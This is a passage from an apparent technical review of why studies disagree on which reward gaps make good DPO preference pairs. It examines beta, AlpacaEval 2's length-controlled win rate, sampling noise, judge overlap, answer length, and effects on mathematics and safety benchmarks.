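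On four datasets, the method's length-controlled win rate was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version that ignored pairs with gaps above ξ scored 57.2 percent, against 57.5 for the standard version. Another version, which reduced wide gaps to ξ, scored 21.7 percent, below the untrained model's 24.0. These results suggest that the policy gains little from pairs it already separates widely, but that narrowing their gaps is harmful.

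Fan and colleagues use "low-gap" in another sense, for datasets scored by ArmoRM, and call datasets scored by PairRM "high-gap". They reason that a stronger reward model can tell closer responses apart. Yet all these datasets were built with Meng and colleagues' procedure, which pairs the best and worst of five responses. A developer looking up the right β for a "high-gap" dataset would first have to find out which meaning applied.

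The choice of loss function is another difference. Deng and colleagues found that training on their selected pairs also beat training on the full dataset with three other methods, including IPO, where the gain was more than 12 points. But Melikidze and colleagues found signs that narrow gaps do less harm with IPO than with DPO.

But β doesn't explain why the main recommendations differ. At β = 0.1, Deng and colleagues favoured the largest gaps, He and colleagues favoured moderate ones, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the gap had little effect once the chosen response was fixed. β may still explain one exception in Xiao and colleagues' results, where the worst response in a large pool did the least harm to Mistral-Instruct, the only model they trained at 0.1. Retraining Mistral-Instruct at 0.01 and one of the Llama models at 0.1 would show whether β was the reason.

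## Do the evaluation benchmarks explain the disagreement?

Noise and the choice of benchmark explain many of the small differences between rules, but they can't explain the sharpest conflict, in which He and colleagues got poor results from wide gaps and Melikidze and colleagues got good ones. Both effects appear on the same benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and are several times the likely error. Most of the studies compared their rules on that benchmark, so a quirk of it could have shaped much of the advice about gaps.

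### From 805 answers to one score

AlpacaEval 2 compares the trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, is given the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the trained model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50 percent means parity.

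Raw win rates reward long answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked the opponent model itself to be either concise or detailed, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent. To correct for this, they fit a regression to the judge's probabilities:

log-odds of a win = a + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + c.

Here a is the model's general strength relative to the opponent, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and c depends on the instruction. The coefficient φ is specific to the model and measures how much length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the probabilities that result when the length term is set to zero.

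Suppose a is −0.4, φ is 0.6, c is zero, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The log-odds are −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.06, which gives a raw win rate of 51 percent. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to −0.4 and the win rate to 40 percent.

Arena-Hard also uses a fixed opponent, but the judge varies between studies. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, whereas He and colleagues used the same early GPT-4 as both judge and opponent. MT-Bench uses ratings out of 10 instead of an opponent, and these ratings depend heavily on the judge. In the results Gao and colleagues list, GPT-4 rated the same models 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did.

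MT-Bench also separates these models poorly. Selective DPO and an older method, SLiC-HF, both scored 7.4 with Mistral-7B, although their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 27.1 and 10.9 percent.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare even on one benchmark. Before DPO, Tulu-3-8B scored 2.57 percent on AlpacaEval 2 in Qi and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4o was the judge, and 12.7 percent in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. That ten-point difference is larger than most effects of gap size, so only comparisons within a study mean much.

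### Agreement with human ratings

According to *RainbowPO* (2024), AlpacaEval's developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with the one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models. Adjusting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement had a p-value of 0.07.

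A correlation of 0.98 sounds nearly perfect, but it leaves room for errors of the size at issue here. The formula for rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With n = 38 and ρ = 0.98, Σd² is about 183, so a typical model sits about two places away from its human ranking. The leading models on the leaderboard were about 1.5 points apart, which makes two places worth roughly three points. The 38 models also differed far more than two copies of Llama-3-8B trained on different pairs, and nobody should assume that the agreement carries over to such close relatives.

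Chatbot Arena is also imperfect. Dubois and colleagues call it a silver standard and note that its users may favour surface features over accuracy.

AlpacaEval 2 compares models with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now almost three years old, and some small models in these studies already beat it. Huang and colleagues' nine-billion-parameter Gemma scored about 67 percent, though few people would take that as proof that it is generally better than GPT-4 Turbo. That score still leaves room for improvement, so AlpacaEval 2 isn't saturated for models of this size. The original AlpacaEval, which uses a weaker opponent, is closer to its ceiling. Deng and colleagues' three best rules all scored between 89 and 92 percent on it, so it could easily miss real differences among them.

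### Sampling error and single training runs

If the trained model won on each prompt independently with probability p, the standard error of its win rate over n prompts would be √[p(1 − p)/n]. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, this is 1.8 points at a win rate of 50 percent and 1.4 points at 20 percent. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, it is 2.2 points at 50 percent. AlpacaEval 2's judge gives probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses with the same average, so 1.8 points is an upper limit on the standard error of the raw win rate. The length adjustment probably adds a little uncertainty.

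The error of a difference between two models depends on whether they do well on the same prompts. If each win rate has a standard error s and the prompt-by-prompt results have a correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

s√[2(1 − r)].

If each model's score has a standard error of s = 1.8 points, the standard error of the difference between two models is 2.5 points when the correlation r between their results on the same prompts is 0, 1.8 when r is 0.5, and 1.1 when r is 0.8. Two versions of one model probably do well on many of the same prompts, so the true standard error is likely below 2.5 points. Calculating r requires the individual judgments, which can't be recovered from the published averages.

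Using the same prompts does not reduce variation between training runs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* averages results over three seeds, and Gao and colleagues used three for their main comparison of easy and hard pairs, but Deng and colleagues trained each model only once.

Xiao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of this variation. They trained Llama-Instruct on eleven pairings from pools of both 200 and 400 samples. For nine of these pairings, the two scores differed by 0.5 to 4.2 points, with a root-mean-square difference of 2.2. If chance caused all of this, each run would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points (2.2/√2). That is probably too high, because the larger pool also changed the training pairs. Two datasets that should have been almost identical, with chosen responses at the maximum or at μ+4σ, gave scores of 48.12 and 48.11, but this difference would understate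 the variation if the runs shared a random seed.

A standard deviation of one point per run seems a fair compromise. With that and r = 0.5, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Noise is then unlikely to explain a difference of five points or more, but could plausibly explain one under about two and a half. The table sorts some of the main AlpacaEval 2 results by these thresholds.

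| Study | Comparison | Difference in points | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Strong-over-weak pairs (DRTS) over two strong responses (DTS) | 22.2 | Clear |
| Xiao and colleagues | Best and worst of five over best and worst of two, Llama-Instruct | 13.4 | Clear |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | Best over low-quality chosen responses | 10.7 | Clear |
| He and colleagues | Gap of 2–3 over gap of 4 or more | 7.4 | Clear |
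| Xiao and colleagues | Rejecting μ−2σ over rejecting the worst of 400 | 7.1 | Clear |
| Deng and colleagues | BeeS over all pairs after three rounds | 4.0 | Uncertain |
| He and colleagues | Gap of 2–3 over gap of 1 | 3.4 | Uncertain |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | Worst over high-quality rejected responses | 2.9 | Uncertain, though from three seeds |
| Xiao and colleagues | Choosing μ+2σ over choosing the best of 400 | 1.6 | Within noise |
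| Qi and colleagues | Lowest implicit gaps over random pairs | 0.9–1.3 | Within noise on each dataset |

In the second row, some widening of the gap helps a lot. Going from two samples to five roughly doubles the expected gap and also improves the chosen response. Mistral-Instruct gained 9.0 points from the same change and Llama-Base 5.9, but Mistral-Base only 0.9.

Researchers who test many rules and recommend the best one tend to overstate its lead. Xiao and colleagues' favoured pair, μ+2σ over μ−2σ, is one of six in the 400-sample run that combine a very good chosen response with a rejected one between μ−2σ and the mean. It scored 2.1 points above the average of the six. If all six were equally good, the best would still score, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above their mean, which is 2.0 points with noise of 1.6 points per run. There is therefore little reason to prefer that exact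 pair to its neighbours.

Qi and colleagues' low-gap pairs beat random ones by small margins, but did so on all four datasets. If the datasets were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 16. The result is some evidence for low-gap pairs, but it is far weaker than the evidence against pairs of strong responses with similar rewards.

### Where the preferred gap changes with the test

In the AIR study, a gap of 2 or 3 scored more than three points higher than a gap of 1 on AlpacaEval 2 but barely higher on Arena-Hard. A researcher who used only Arena-Hard would have found no reason to avoid a gap of 1. On both benchmarks, though, gaps of 4 or more did much worse.

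Xiao and colleagues' case against using the worst response as the rejected one also depends on the benchmark. Replacing the worst of 400 responses with one near μ−2σ added 7.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but raised the Arena-Hard score only from 34.5 to 37.3 percent. An increase of 2.8 points on 500 prompts could be noise, so the evidence for a sharp penalty comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. Wide gaps lowered the Arena-Hard score by 11.8 points in the AIR study, so the benchmark can detect a penalty for bad pairs, and insensitivity does not obviously explain the small increase.

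Deng and colleagues found that the better gap measure varied by dataset. Large explicit gaps worked much better than large implicit ones on TL;DR, large implicit gaps worked better on HH, and the two were nearly tied on UltraFeedback. But each dataset had its own test prompts and judge instructions, so the effect of the benchmark can't be separated from that of the training data.

### Length

Length could explain part of the success of wide gaps. If a reward model scores long answers higher, the chosen responses in wide-gap pairs will tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and training on these pairs will make the policy write more.

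He et al. found no significant relation between length and score in their data, so the chosen responses in their wide-gap pairs shouldn't have been much longer on average than the rejected ones. Of the two models that probably wrote many of the rejected responses, Phi-3-mini averaged 589 tokens, the second-longest of the 17 models, and the smallest Qwen2 model averaged 283, the second-shortest.

Selecting wide gaps didn't lengthen the trained model's answers in Deng and colleagues' iterative experiment either. After three rounds, the model derived from the base version of Llama-3-8B wrote answers about 6 percent shorter when trained on the pairs BeeS selected than when trained on all pairs. Repeated training affected length much more than selection did. When trained on all pairs, Llama-Instruct's answers grew by 32 percent between the first round and the third. Its raw win rate rose by 9.2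 points over the same rounds, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 4.0 points.

Raw and length-controlled win rates mostly rank the gaps in the same order. Deng and colleagues compared five ways of selecting pairs, along with the full dataset, in four combinations of model and data. The two measures gave the same order in three combinations. In the fourth, they differed only in the order of two adjacent entries in the middle of the ranking.

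The clearest exception is Xiao and colleagues' Llama-Base, which got its best raw result with a much narrower gap than its best length-controlled result. When a model's length-controlled result is higher than its raw one, its answers are usually shorter than the opponent's. When the highest-reward response was the chosen one, Llama-Base's length-controlled result exceeded its raw result by 5.4 points with the rejected response at μ−2σ, but by only 0.4 points with it at μ+σ. The wider gap therefore seems to have made the model's answers shorter.

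Llama-Instruct showed the opposite pattern. In the 400-sample run, its length-controlled figure was 1.1 points below the raw one with the rejected response at μ−2σ and 4.0 points above it at μ+σ, so the narrower gap seems to have shortened this model's answers. If a wider gap has opposite effects on length in two Llama models, length is unlikely to explain why researchers disagree about gaps.

Length still affects the adjusted win rate, however. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 21.6 percent when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise and 33.8 percent when they asked for detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey length limits. Changing only the limit moved its length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 percent. That six-point range is larger than the difference between many pairing rules, so studies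 should report answer lengths alongside the adjusted score.

### When similar judges score the pairs and the results

A reward model's score reflects both real quality and the model's own quirks. Suppose that these two parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances q² and e². For a pair with an explicit gap g, the expected gap in real quality is

g × q² / (q² + e²).

If the variances are equal, a gap of 4 contains on average 2 points of quality and 2 points of quirk. A separate judge with different quirks will reward the policy only for the quality. If the same reward model also evaluates the policy, it will reward both.

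In this simple model, quality makes up the same share of every gap. A shared judge would therefore exaggerate the benefit of wide explicit gaps over random pairs or implicit gaps, but it wouldn't change which explicit gap scores best. If large scoring errors were more common than a normal distribution implies, error would make up a greater share of the widest gaps, which could then score best with the shared judge but worse with other judges.

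The overlap between the models that graded the training data and those that judged the results varies by study. Yang et al. used PairRM both to label pairs and as their main judge, with GPT-4 as a check. GPT-4 scored the original UltraFeedback answers that Deng et al. and Gao et al. used for training, and GPT-4 models also judged most of the results. Their policies may therefore have learned some of the judge's preferences, regardless of the reward gap. He et al. had less overlap, with Llama or Qwen grading the pairs and GPT models judging the chat benchmarks. Moderate gaps performed best with either grader.

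In the AIR study, training on Llama's grades produced better policies than training on those of a Skywork reward model with a higher RewardBench score. Part of the reason may again be that Llama, a chat model, gives high grades to the same answers as GPT-4. That can't be the whole reason, because the policy trained on Llama's grades did better on every benchmark, including LiveBench and the Eurus suite, which check answers against known solutions.

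### Mathematics, code and safety

Tests with checkable answers don't depend on a judge's preferences, but their scores change much less with the choice of pairs. With all five AIR recommendations applied, the model scored 58.38 on the Eurus suite, which covers code, mathematics, logic and instruction-following. That was only 2.6 points above the untrained model, while the Arena-Hard score rose by 25.1. The LiveBench score rose by 2.1 points, but with 1,136 questions its standard error is about 1.3 points, so even the combined effect of the five changes is hard to distinguish from noise. The gap rule alone moved the Eurus and LiveBench scores in opposite directions.

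Under Xiao and colleagues' worst-of-five rule, the reward gap widens as the pool of samples grows. As the pool grew from five samples to 200, GSM8K scores varied between 75.2 and 77.3 percent with no clear trend, and TruthfulQA scores fell from 40.6 to 39.7. Chat scores rose over the same range, so the pairs that improved chat brought no visible benefit or clear harm in mathematics.

Gao and colleagues found that Selective DPO, despite its gains in chat, scored below ordinary DPO on the mathematics test GSM8K in all four models. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, changed by two points or less. Averaged over six academic tests, Selective DPO did worse than DPO in three of the four models. Gao and colleagues suggest using a chat benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 to decide how many pairs to keep, which could lead a developer to discard the mathematics pairs without noticing that the model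 had become worse at mathematics.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also found that outside chat, unlike in chat, the quality of the rejected response mattered almost as much as that of the chosen one. None of this establishes which gap is best for mathematics or code. Cai and colleagues experimented on code, but they varied the source of the rejected programs, not the gap.

There is even less evidence on safety. Deng and colleagues tested on HH, which contains harmlessness data, but they asked GPT-4 which response was "more helpful or harmless" and reported a single win rate. A model could raise that win rate by becoming more helpful without becoming any safer. A refusal may also be far more harmless than a compliant answer but far less helpful, so a reward model that blends helpfulness and harmlessness could give the two responses nearly equal scores.
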